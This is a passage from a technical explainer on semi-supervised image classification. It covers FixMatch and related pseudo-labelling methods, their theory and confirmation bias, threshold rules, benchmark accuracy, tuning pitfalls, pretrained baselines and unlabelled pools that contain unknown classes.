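- In each class, fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong.
- The expansion factor is above 3 for groups up to the size of the largest mislabelled share in any class.
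- Augmentation rarely carries an image into another class. The share of images for which it can do so is at most μ.

The error of the second classifier is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

In this formula, c cannot exceed 1 divided by the largest mislabelled share of any class. If 20% of the labels in every class are wrong, c is at most 5, because a fifth of a class can grow only fivefold before it fills the class. With c = 5 and μ = 0, the bound is half of 20%, or 10%. If μ is 1%, the bound rises to 12.5%.

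The bound is 10% instead of zero because the proof counts only direct neighbours. Suppose the second classifier is consistent but still calls six of the mislabelled dogs cats. Their neighbourhood contains at least 30 photographs, of which at most 20 had a wrong label, so at least ten had the right one. Consistency forces the classifier to call those ten cats too. It then contradicts at least 24 labels, the ten correct ones and the 14 wrong ones that it fixed. A classifier that was right about every dog would contradict only 20, so it would fit the labels better. With five errors the two counts can be equal, so the proof can't rule out five. The same arithmetic allows at most five new errors among the dogs whose labels were right.

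Good first labels improve much more than poor ones. With the largest possible c and μ = 0, the bound is 2.2% if 10% of the first labels in each class are wrong, but 25.7% if 30% are. Later work keeps similar conditions. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem to errors that count more in some classes than in others, and again requires an expansion factor above 3. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes another theorem, in which self-training comes close to the best possible classifier if the first labels' error is below a fixed constant.

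The theory also supports strong augmentation, which enlarges every neighbourhood and so raises the expansion factor c. For bell-shaped clusters, Wei and colleagues calculate that tripling the neighbourhood radius raises c from 1.5 to 6, though the higher figure holds only for groups of up to 16% of a class. But augmentation that changes an image's class raises μ.

Expansion is hard to check on real photographs because it concerns every image that could occur, and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a network that generates images. When they searched its possible outputs, they found correctly classified neighbours close to misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. This supports the expansion assumption for generated images, which may be more smoothly connected than real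 ones. The theorem also assumes that the pseudo-labels stay fixed, whereas FixMatch makes new ones at every step and discards those below its confidence threshold.

### Which features does the network learn?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) model a small, three-layer convolutional network in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*. In their model, each class has two features, such as wheels and headlights for a car, and either is enough to identify it. Most images are "multi-view" and show both features, while a few are "single-view" and show only one clearly.

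In supervised training, the network learns one feature per class, and which feature it learns is partly chance. Once it can recognise cars by their wheels, it classifies nearly all the labelled cars correctly, so the loss is small and further training does little to teach it the headlights.

FixMatch begins the same way, because few predictions are confident enough at first to pass the threshold. Once the network has learned to recognise wheels, it confidently and correctly pseudo-labels unlabelled cars that show both wheels and headlights. Strong augmentation sometimes hides the wheels, and the network must then predict "car" from the headlights alone, which it gets wrong until it learns that feature too. Images with visible wheels already have a low loss, so those with hidden wheels dominate this phase of training.

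The theorem applies when there are many classes, far more unlabelled images than labelled ones, and a small learning rate. After enough steps, FixMatch then almost certainly classifies every training image correctly, and it is very likely to classify a new image correctly, whether multi-view or single-view. Supervised training does equally well on multi-view images but gets only about 50% of single-view images right, because about half of them show the feature it did not learn.

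In one of several supporting experiments, Li and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction, to networks trained on CIFAR-100. In their examples, the supervised network relied on the front wheel of a bicycle and the FixMatch network on both wheels, though FixMatch still missed parts of a bus. These pictures were selected, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

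Changing the size of the grey square in Cutout is a better test, since a larger square is more likely to hide a feature. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FixMatch's accuracy rose from 48.7% with a square 4 pixels wide to 55.2% with one 16 pixels wide. Li and colleagues then used Grad-CAM to place the square over the region the network relied on. If the theory is right, this should help most when the square is small, because a small square placed at random would usually miss that region. This placement raised accuracy by 4.1 points at 4 pixels and by 0.6 points at 16.

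Li and colleagues also trained FixMatch with no extra images, using only the labelled images as its unlabelled pool. On STL-10 with 250 images, accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 44.1% for supervised training. A large part of FixMatch's benefit can therefore come from how it uses images rather than how many it has. But their supervised baseline leaves out both the unlabelled loss and all strong augmentation, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from pseudo-labels and how much from training on strongly augmented images.

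The theorem doesn't explain all of FixMatch's advantage either. It assumes that single-view images are rare, so getting half of them wrong would hardly affect overall accuracy, but the gaps in the experiments are much larger. Some of that difference probably comes from labels spreading between neighbouring images, which matters most when each class has only a few labels.

### Confirmation bias

Both theories need most of the pseudo-labels to be right. Consistency spreads whichever label is more common in a cluster, so if 60 of the 100 dogs in the example had started out with the label "cat", the consistent classifier that fits the labels best would have called all 100 cats.

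*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. When the network predicts the wrong class for an image and trains on that prediction, it becomes more confident in it. The next pseudo-label is then more likely to be wrong in the same way, and the network becomes harder to correct.

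To measure this, they took all the images that the network classified wrongly and computed the average cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and its prediction, which for C classes is

r = average of −(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ

With ten classes, r is 2.3 when the probabilities are all equal and 4.2 when one class has 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. In plain pseudo-labelling, r rose sharply during training, so the network was becoming more certain of its mistakes.

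They used full sets of class probabilities as pseudo-labels, updated them after every pass through the data, and applied no confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10 they tried two remedies, MixUp, whose blended labels discourage extreme confidence, and putting at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels, a random batch contains only about one.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
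|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| MixUp | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had a test error of 43.6%. The comparison is rough because that network also had dropout and more augmentation, but it suggests that plain pseudo-labelling did more harm than good. With 4,000 labels, the remedies made much less difference. Even with both remedies, a different network design trained with 500 labels had an error of 29.5%, which fell to 10.9% when Arazo and colleagues added dropout and colour changes.

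*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that the bias gets worse with fewer labels, measured by how many pseudo-labels were still wrong at the end of training. Its experiments suggest that most of the harm happens early, since better pseudo-labels at the start improved the final result.

Self-training can also go wrong when it lasts too long. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, proved this for linear regression with more features than data points. A first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns only from the predictions of the one before it, on fresh data. Each round removes noise but also some of the signal. In their simplest case, the noise from the original labels shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ per round, and the share of the signal left after t rounds is

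(s / (s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹

Here s is the strength of the signal direction in the data and τ is the ratio of features to data points, minus one. With s = 25 and τ = 1, three rounds cut the noise to an eighth and leave 85% of the signal. Ten rounds cut the noise to about a thousandth but leave only 65% of the signal. The test error therefore falls at first and then rises. FixMatch trains on the true labels at every step, which should slow the loss of signal, so the result is a warning about training only on a model's own output.

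### The number and the quality of pseudo-labels

FixMatch guards against confirmation bias with its fixed threshold of 0.95. *MTSSL* (2026) describes the drawback, which is that a high threshold leaves few pseudo-labels to learn from. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, give both sides of this trade-off an exact definition. Let w(p) be the weight that a rule gives to an unlabelled image with prediction p. In FixMatch, it is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Then

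quantity = average of w(p) over the unlabelled images

quality = (total weight of the images with a correct pseudo-label) / (total weight of all the images)

If a model labels five images with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, and only the last label is wrong, a threshold of 0.95 gives a quantity of 0.4 and a quality of 1. With no threshold, the quantity is 1 and the quality is 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would be best, but nobody can find it without knowing the true labels.

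Chen and colleagues show the problem on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents with four labelled points. FixMatch left out about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch, which lowers the threshold for some classes, used many more, but about 16% of those it used were wrong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, explain why the right threshold changes during training. They consider two classes along a line, with the boundary at m and a confidence in the right-hand class of

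s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m)))

The number β grows as the network becomes more confident. For a point at distance 1 from the boundary, the confidence is 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.953 when β = 3. At β = 3 the point passes a threshold of 0.95, although the boundary has not moved and the point's label is no more likely to be right. A fixed threshold is therefore very strict early in training and lenient later. Wang and colleagues conclude that the threshold should start low and rise with the network's confidence. It should also differ between classes, because a network is less confident about classes that resemble each other.

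### FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch

Three well-known methods change how FixMatch selects pseudo-labels and leave the rest largely as it is. If the weak view of an unlabelled CIFAR-10 photograph gets a probability of 0.85 for "cat", FixMatch does not use that prediction as a pseudo-label.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lower the threshold for classes that the network is learning slowly. For each class c, the code counts the unlabelled images that the network has assigned to c with a confidence above 0.95. It divides this count, σ(c), by the largest count of any class:

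β(c) = σ(c) / max σ

threshold for c = 0.95 × β(c) / (2 − β(c))

If cats have 4,000 confident images and the best-learned class has 5,000, β is 0.8 and the threshold for cats is 0.63. The photograph passes and counts in full. It would fail if β were above 0.944, because the threshold would then exceed 0.85.

Early in training the counts are small and unreliable, so the code divides them by the number of images that have never passed 0.95 if that number is larger than the biggest count. With 2,000 images confidently labelled "cat" and 30,000 that have never passed 0.95, the threshold for cats is 0.03. With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 0.1, so every image that the network labels "cat" passes at this stage.

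FreeMatch has no preset threshold. It keeps a running average τ of the network's top probability on unlabelled images, which starts at 1 divided by the number of classes. It also keeps a running average p̃(c) of the probability that the network gives to each class, and sets

threshold for c = τ × p̃(c) / max p̃

If the average confidence is 0.90, and the average probability is 0.08 for cats and 0.11 for the most predicted class, the threshold for cats is 0.65. The photograph passes again. If "cat" were the most predicted class, the threshold would be 0.90 and the photograph would fail. A separate loss term encourages the network to spread its predictions over all the classes.

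SoftMatch replaces the threshold with a gradual weight. It tracks the mean μ and the variance σ² of the top probability, and gives an image with top probability p the weight

w = exp(−(p − μ)² / (2σ²)) if p < μ, and w = 1 otherwise

With a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the photograph gets a weight of 0.88. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues divide the variance by 4, which makes the curve steeper and lowers the weight to 0.61. An image with a confidence of 0.75 would then get a weight of only 0.01.

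SoftMatch also gives more weight to classes that the network predicts too rarely. Before it calculates the weight, it adjusts the probabilities as ReMixMatch's distribution alignment does, but always treats the classes as equally common. Suppose the rest of the photograph's probability, 0.15, is on "dog", and the network's average predictions are 0.08 for cats and 0.11 for dogs. The adjusted confidence is 0.89 and the weight is 0.96. The pseudo-label still comes from the original prediction, so the adjustment cannot turn a right label into a wrong one.

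| Rule | Threshold for "cat" in the example | Weight of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 0.95 | 0 |
| FlexMatch | 0.63 | 1 |
| FreeMatch | 0.65 | 1 |
| SoftMatch, before the class adjustment | None | 0.61 |

Flexible thresholds can greatly speed up learning. After 200,000 steps on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had 56% accuracy and had learned half of the classes poorly, while FlexMatch had reached 94%. FixMatch's average error of 44% means that the error on at least one class exceeded the one-third limit in Wei and colleagues' theorem. FixMatch still recovered later, so meeting that limit is sufficient but not necessary for self-training to help.

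Small details of the threshold rule also matter. Wang and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, and the error was 7.5% with the fixed threshold, 5.0% with FlexMatch's rule and 4.9% with FreeMatch's. Combining FreeMatch's running average with FlexMatch's class factor gave an error of 8.4%, worse than with the fixed threshold.

On SVHN, the house-number dataset, lower thresholds increased the error. With 1,000 labels, FlexMatch had an error of 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because some digits are less common than others. FlexMatch uses a small count as a sign of slow learning, but a class can also have a small count because it has few images. A digit half as common as the most common one has a β of about 0.5 even when the network has learned both perfectly, so its threshold stays near 0.32 and wrong labels keep getting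 through. Wang and colleagues had to keep FreeMatch's thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95 on this dataset.

All these rules use confidence as a proxy for correctness. *CoVar* (2026) notes that confident pseudo-labels can be inaccurate. According to *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026), thresholding works in practice, but its theoretical justification is still heuristic.

### Images from outside the known classes

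Neither theory covers outliers. Wei and colleagues assume that every image belongs to one of the known classes, and Li and colleagues generate each image by first picking a known class. Their theorems limit only the confusion between known classes, so if those classes are all animals, a network could still call a truck a horse. The feature-learning account also suggests that if a network has learned to recognise a car by its wheels alone, it may call a tractor a car.

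Neither FixMatch's threshold nor the newer selection rules check whether an image belongs to any known class. If a photograph of a truck gets a probability of 0.85 for "horse", FixMatch leaves it out. FlexMatch and FreeMatch train on it as a horse if their threshold for horses is low enough, and SoftMatch gives it a reduced weight.

Lower thresholds admit more images of every kind, and the added images may include a larger share of outliers. *SCOMatch* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) selects the unlabelled images with the lowest top probabilities as likely outliers. To the extent that this works, outliers are more common among less confident images.

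That doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The unlabelled pool of STL-10 includes objects from outside its ten known classes. With 40 labels, the error on the known classes was 36.0% for FixMatch, 29.2% for FlexMatch and 15.6% for FreeMatch.

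## How accurate are these methods on standard benchmarks?

FixMatch classifies 94.93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when trained with 250 labelled images, and 88.61% when trained with 40, four per class. Sohn and colleagues averaged each result over five random draws of labelled images, and the standard deviation was 0.33 percentage points with 250 labels and 3.35 with 40. The same network reached 58% with 250 labels and 35% with 40 when it trained on the labelled images alone, with the same kind of strong augmentation.

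These gains are large, but their size depends on choices outside the method, such as how long the network is trained and how good the baseline is. Networks pretrained at large scale gain much less from unlabelled images than networks trained from scratch.

### The benchmarks and the usual network

In most standard benchmarks, researchers hide nearly all the labels of a fully labelled dataset. The number of labels they keep is called the label budget.

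| Benchmark | Training images | Classes | Usual label budgets | Network in the FixMatch paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 small photographs | 10 | 40, 250, 4,000 | WRN-28-2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 small photographs | 100 | 400, 2,500, 10,000 | WRN-28-8 |
| SVHN | About 73,000 house numbers | 10 | 40, 250, 1,000 | WRN-28-2 |
| STL-10 | 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled photographs | 10 | 1,000 | WRN-37-2 |
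| ImageNet | 1.2 million photographs | 1,000 | 1% or 10% of the labels | ResNet-50 |

On ImageNet, 10% of the labels is about 120 per class and 1% is about 12.

WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with more channels per layer than the standard design. In WRN-28-2, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width. This network is small, with 1.5 million weights. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) uses it as a common network because it was widely used and nobody had adapted it to a particular semi-supervised method. Earlier published results were hard to compare because several groups had written their own versions of a 13-layer network, with different augmentation and training schedules.

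### Results for networks trained from scratch

The table below gives the accuracy, in percent, that Sohn and colleagues reported in 2020. They ran every method in the same code, so the figures for the older methods differ from those in the papers that introduced them. The FixMatch and labels-only columns both use CTAugment.

| Benchmark and labels | Labels only | Pseudo-Label | Mean Teacher | MixMatch | UDA | ReMixMatch | FixMatch |
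|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 35.5 | – | – | 52.5 | 71.0 | 80.9 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 58.1 | 50.2 | 67.7 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 90.8 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 20.2 | – | – | 32.4 | 40.7 | 55.7 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 45.8 | 42.6 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 71.7 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
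| SVHN, 40 | 57.0 | – | – | 57.5 | 47.4 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| SVHN, 250 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 80.1 | 72.0 | 78.6 | 89.6 | 92.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

The methods differ most when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, UDA and FixMatch are 18 points apart with 40 labels and less than one point apart with 4,000. Pseudo-Label is less accurate than the labels-only network in all seven rows where it has a result. Strong augmentation probably explains much of this gap, since the labels-only network used it and the early semi-supervised methods did not.

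The choice of strong augmentation also affects FixMatch's accuracy. With RandAugment instead of CTAugment, accuracy was 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on SVHN, each with 40 labels, and 92.0% on STL-10.

On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, FixMatch had an accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 68.8% for UDA. The correct class was among FixMatch's five most probable classes for 89.1% of the images. S4L, an earlier method, reached 69.7%, and two extra training phases raised this to 73.2%. With 1% of the labels, FixMatch with distribution alignment reached 32.9%.

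With FlexMatch and FreeMatch at about 95% on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, that dataset no longer separates good methods well.

### The choice of labelled images

Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one label per class to see how much the labelled images matter. They drew four random sets of ten images and trained on each four times. Accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 85.3%, with a median of 64.3%. It varied less between runs on the same set, from 61% to 67% for the first set and from 68% to 75% for the second.

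They suspected that some sets contained poor examples of their classes. To test this, they divided a ranking of the training images, from most to least typical, into eight equal parts and drew a labelled set from each. The median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images, 65% with images from the middle of the ranking and 10%, which is chance, with the least typical. The experiment confirms the explanation but offers no practical way to choose images, because the ranking came from networks trained on all the labels.

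Accuracy also varies with the random seed used in training. Five runs on the same 40 labels, each with a different seed, had accuracies between 86.7% and 94.5%. Their standard deviation was about 3 points, almost as large as the 3.35 points across different label draws. With 40 labels, a difference of a few points between two methods therefore means little unless each method has been run many times.

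### Training length

In *C-Score*, a study of contaminated pools, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained for 51,200 steps, about a twentieth of the 1,048,576 in the standard FixMatch run on small images. With 40 CIFAR-10 labels and a clean pool, their FixMatch networks averaged 71.3% accuracy over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and their FlexMatch networks averaged 79.2%. The FixMatch average is 17 points below the original FixMatch result. The shorter training is the most likely reason for most of that gap, because the network and batch sizes were the same, although the code differed too.

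Accuracy depends on the planned length of a training run as well as the number of steps completed. In the FlexMatch experiments, FixMatch's 56% accuracy after 200,000 steps came early in a much longer run. The standard schedule lowers the learning rate as the planned end approaches, and a network often improves late in that process, so a run planned to end at 200,000 steps could have given a different result.

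Short training runs are tempting because full ones take days. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *USB*, estimated that one FixMatch run on a single V100 graphics processor takes 110 hours for CIFAR-10 and 300 hours for CIFAR-100. Their benchmark of 15 image, text and audio tasks uses pretrained networks, which cut training on the image tasks from about a million steps to 200,000.

For each image task, Wang and colleagues report the highest accuracy that any saved version of the network reached, so that methods that learn slowly are compared fairly with those that learn quickly. These tasks have no validation images, so the researchers choose the best version by its test accuracy. A user has no labelled test set to choose with, so should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

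### Tuning on labels that a user would not have

Researchers usually choose a semi-supervised method's settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the unlabelled loss, by comparing accuracy on a validation set of labelled images held out of training. In the common SVHN experiment, the network trains with 1,000 labels, but the validation set has about 7,000. Oliver and colleagues point out that anyone who had those 7,000 labels in practice would train on them.

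A small validation set gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With n validation images, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|measured error − true error| < p) > 1 − 2 exp(−2np²)

To be 95% certain that the measurement is within one percentage point (p = 0.01), about 18,400 images (n) are needed. With 1,000 images, the same formula guarantees the measurement only to within 4.3 points, and with 100, only to within 13.6. Many of the differences between methods in the table are smaller than that.

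Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound, and two methods tested on the same images tend to make some of the same errors, which makes their difference easier to measure. Oliver and colleagues therefore also checked how much the results varied across small validation sets drawn from SVHN. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 images but not with 100 (a tenth of the number of training labels), even when they compared the methods on the same images.

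FixMatch is less exposed to this problem than most methods because it uses nearly the same settings on all the small-image benchmarks. But a user with 40 labels still cannot reliably check whether those settings suit a new dataset.

### The strength of the baseline

Unlabelled images are useful to the extent that they improve on the best result from labelled images alone. Authors have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than this labels-only baseline. Oliver and colleagues found two papers that seemed to use the same baseline model but reported accuracies for it that were up to 15 points apart.

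Oliver et al. (2018) gave every method, including the labels-only baseline, 1,000 trials to find good settings. Laine and Aila had reported that the Π-model raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 65.2% to 87.6%. In the new comparison, the Π-model raised it from 79.7% to 83.6%, a gain of about 4 points instead of 22. The best method, virtual adversarial training with an entropy term, reached 86.9%.

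They then tried to match that figure without unlabelled images. A larger network with strong regularisation, trained on only the 4,000 labelled images, reached 86.6%. As they acknowledge, this is not a fair comparison of methods, but it shows that changing the network can improve accuracy as much as adding 41,000 unlabelled images.

Pretraining gave even higher accuracy. The standard small network reached 87.9% when it was trained first on shrunken ImageNet photographs and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. ImageNet shares many classes with CIFAR-10, but removing the 252 most similar ones lowered accuracy only to 87.1%. The same approach gave no convincing results on house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet photographs.

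Oliver and colleagues tested the effect of more unlabelled data on SVHN by training with 1,000 labels and adding the dataset's 531,131 extra digit images in stages. Accuracy levelled off at around 80,000 unlabelled images, then seemed to fall slightly for pseudo-labelling and the Π-model.

FixMatch, which appeared two years later, outperforms even a much stronger labels-only baseline. With 4,000 labels and strong augmentation, the labels-only network reaches 86% to 87% accuracy, about the same as the best semi-supervised result in 2018, and FixMatch adds about nine points to that. With 250 labels, it adds more than 30 points. The case for using unlabelled images is therefore strong when labels are very scarce and the network starts from random weights, but a pretrained network is a harder baseline to beat.

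### Starting from a pretrained network

Wang and colleagues left CIFAR-10 and SVHN out of the USB benchmark because the best methods were already nearly as accurate on them as models trained with every label. For most of the image tasks, they started from a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) already trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, this pretrained network reached 73.9% accuracy without any unlabelled images, while FixMatch trained from scratch reached 50.1% with the same number of labels and the full unlabelled pool. Adding unlabelled images raised the pretrained network's accuracy to 80.5% with FixMatch and 83.2% with ReMixMatch, compared with 91.6% when it trained on all 50,000 labels.

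The gain varied with the task. With 40 labels, FixMatch raised accuracy from 83.1% to 93.6% on the EuroSAT satellite images, but only from 74.0% to 76.0% on STL-10. FixMatch matched or beat the labels-only baseline in all nine image settings, while MixMatch fell below it in four. FixMatch did worse on text, lowering accuracy with 40 labels from 85.0% to 77.2% on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories.

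Newer pretrained networks have learned from far more images. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested two of them. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. A simple linear classifier on DINOv2's unchanged features already reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10, so Zhang and colleagues chose six tasks on which unchanged features do poorly:

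- textures
- scenes
- satellite images
- eye disease in retinal photographs
- counting objects
- estimating distance from a car

Each task had two label budgets, which gives 12 combinations of task and budget. Across the tasks, the budgets ranged from 1 to 80 labels per class. To avoid relying on hidden labels, the researchers chose the training settings using seven measures that need only unlabelled images, such as how well the predictions agree with clusters in the features.

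They also compared ways to adapt the networks. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while LoRA and AdaptFormer leave the pretrained weights fixed and train a small number of added ones. The table gives average percentage accuracy over the 12 settings. Its last column shows results for a method that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Network and adaptation | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | Combined pseudo-labels |
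|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all weights | 47.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 60.8 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, all weights | 43.5 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 60.6 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 61.5 |

FixMatch is less accurate than the labels-only network in every row. SoftMatch is more accurate than that network in two rows, both with CLIP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong pseudo-labels damage the general features learned in pretraining, especially when training can change every weight.

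The results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With CLIP, LoRA and one label per class, SoftMatch raised accuracy on the satellite images from 59.5% to 78.7%. With DINOv2, LoRA and ten labels per class, FixMatch lowered accuracy on the distance task from 71.7% to 42.9%. FineSSL, which *Erasing the Bias* (2024) introduced specifically for adapting pretrained networks, was just as uneven. With DINOv2 and LoRA, it raised accuracy on the satellite images from 63.1% to 87.4% with two labels per class, but halved accuracy on the retinal images with 80 labels per class.

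The comparison favours the labels-only baseline in its tuning. With LoRA, the search covered 24 combinations of settings for the labels-only runs but only three learning rates for the semi-supervised runs, which otherwise kept default values. The batches also contained one unlabelled image per labelled image, whereas FixMatch normally uses seven. The results show that existing methods can fail on pretrained networks when the methods are tuned little, but not how well they could perform at their best.

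The method in the last column is simpler than FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues first adapt CLIP and DINOv2 to the labelled images, once with LoRA and once with AdaptFormer, which gives four classifiers. Each classifier predicts a class for every unlabelled image, and the share of predictions for each class becomes the target. If three predict "forest" and one predicts "river", the target is 0.75 forest and 0.25 river. They then train a fresh copy of one pretrained network on these targets once, without a confidence threshold.

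With LoRA or AdaptFormer, this method beat the labels-only network by 5 to 10 points. Some of that gain comes from combining two pretrained networks, since the labels-only network uses just one. When both voters came from the same pretrained network, the gain was 0.7 to 6.3 points, which is a better estimate of what the unlabelled images add.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, also found modest gains from FixMatch when they trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100. With 200 labels, accuracy was 64.7% using the labels alone and averaged 65.7% or 67.8% with FixMatch, depending on which outliers were in the unlabelled pool. With 1,000 labels, FixMatch raised accuracy from 80.1% to between 82.7% and 83.8%. The FixMatch figures are averages over pools with up to 80% outliers, so they may understate the benefit of a pool without outliers.

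Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, tested plain pseudo-labelling on photographs of clouds, using fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of the pseudo-labels they accepted were correct, yet they found no large or consistent gain over training on the true labels alone. The accepted images came mostly from easy classes, such as clear sky, so the classifier learned little from them. Larger label budgets also left little room for improvement, since accuracy was 73.0% with 40% of the true labels and 73.5% with all of them. The experiment used no augmentation, so it does not test the main source of FixMatch's benefit.

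### What accuracy does not measure

Every test image in these benchmarks belongs to a known class, even in STL-10, whose unlabelled pool contains other objects, and in an experiment where Oliver and colleagues deliberately added unknown classes to the pool. Accuracy depends only on whether the right class has the highest logit, not on how high that logit is.

Suppose two networks classify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, each with a confidence above 0.9. On photographs of house numbers, the first network's confidence is about 0.3 and the second's is about 0.99. Both networks have an accuracy of 100%, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject the house numbers only with the first network.

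## Does accuracy suffer when the unlabelled images include unknown classes?

Most of the results so far come from unlabelled pools that contain only known classes. Including unknown classes usually lowers accuracy on the known ones, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending on the method, the number of labels and the kind of outlier. Even when accuracy falls, it can still be higher than it would be from training on the labelled images alone.

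### The first tests

Oliver and colleagues used a face recognition example to explain why clean benchmarks can mislead. A classifier that has to tell ten people apart may have only a few photographs of each. Adding a large collection of random people's faces provides plenty of unlabelled images, but hardly any show one of the ten. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 tested a milder case.

The networks were trained to recognise the six animal classes, with 400 labelled images for each. The unlabelled pool always contained four classes, and the mismatch was the percentage of those four that were not among the six. At a mismatch of 25%, the pool held three animal classes and one vehicle class. At 100%, it held only vehicles.

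Oliver and colleagues tested methods then in use, including pseudo-labelling, the Π-model, Mean Teacher and virtual adversarial training. With some mismatched pools of unlabelled images, networks trained with these methods made more errors than a network trained on the 2,400 labelled images alone. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the settings for these pools, and note that doing so might narrow the gap.

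### Learning which images to use

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, tried to prevent this harm by learning a weight for each unlabelled image. Their method, DS3L, trains the classifier on

L = Σ H(y, p(x)) + Σ w(u) · Ω(u)

where Ω(u) is the consistency loss on the unlabelled image u, and w(u) is the weight that a separate weighting function gives it. Training adjusts this function so that the classifier does well on the labelled images.

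At each step, the code updates the classifier with the current weights and then works out how different weights would have changed the labelled loss. A larger weight on u moves the classifier further in the direction −∇Ω(u). With a learning rate of η, each extra unit of weight changes the labelled loss by about

−η · ∇L_labelled · ∇Ω(u)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this quantity is negative and the weight goes up, but if they conflict, the weight goes down. The extra computation roughly triples the training time.

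Guo and colleagues used the same six animal classes, with 2,400 labelled images and 20,000 unlabelled ones. When 40% of the unlabelled images came from unknown classes, many of the older methods were less accurate than training on the labelled images alone. Their method, DS3L, was still more accurate than that baseline when the share was above 60%. It also separated unknown-class from known-class images better than softmax confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.923 when 10% of the unlabelled images were from unknown classes, and 0.895 against 0.850 when 60% were.

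According to the paper's abstract, DS3L is "never worse" than learning from labels alone, but the theorem behind this claim covers only the average loss on the labelled training images. The theorem compares DS3L with the network that has the lowest possible loss on those images, so DS3L can at best equal it. A large network can fit a few thousand labelled images almost perfectly with or without unlabelled images. The theorem therefore guarantees little about accuracy on new images, and the evidence that DS3L is safe comes from the experiments.

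### Adding outliers without removing anything

These experiments added outliers and removed known-class images at the same time, so either change might explain a fall in accuracy. In a pool of 20,000 images, for example, raising the share of outliers from zero to 60% also removes 12,000 known-class images. Oliver and colleagues' test removed whole classes from the unlabelled data too, and at 50% mismatch, four of the six animal classes had no unlabelled images.

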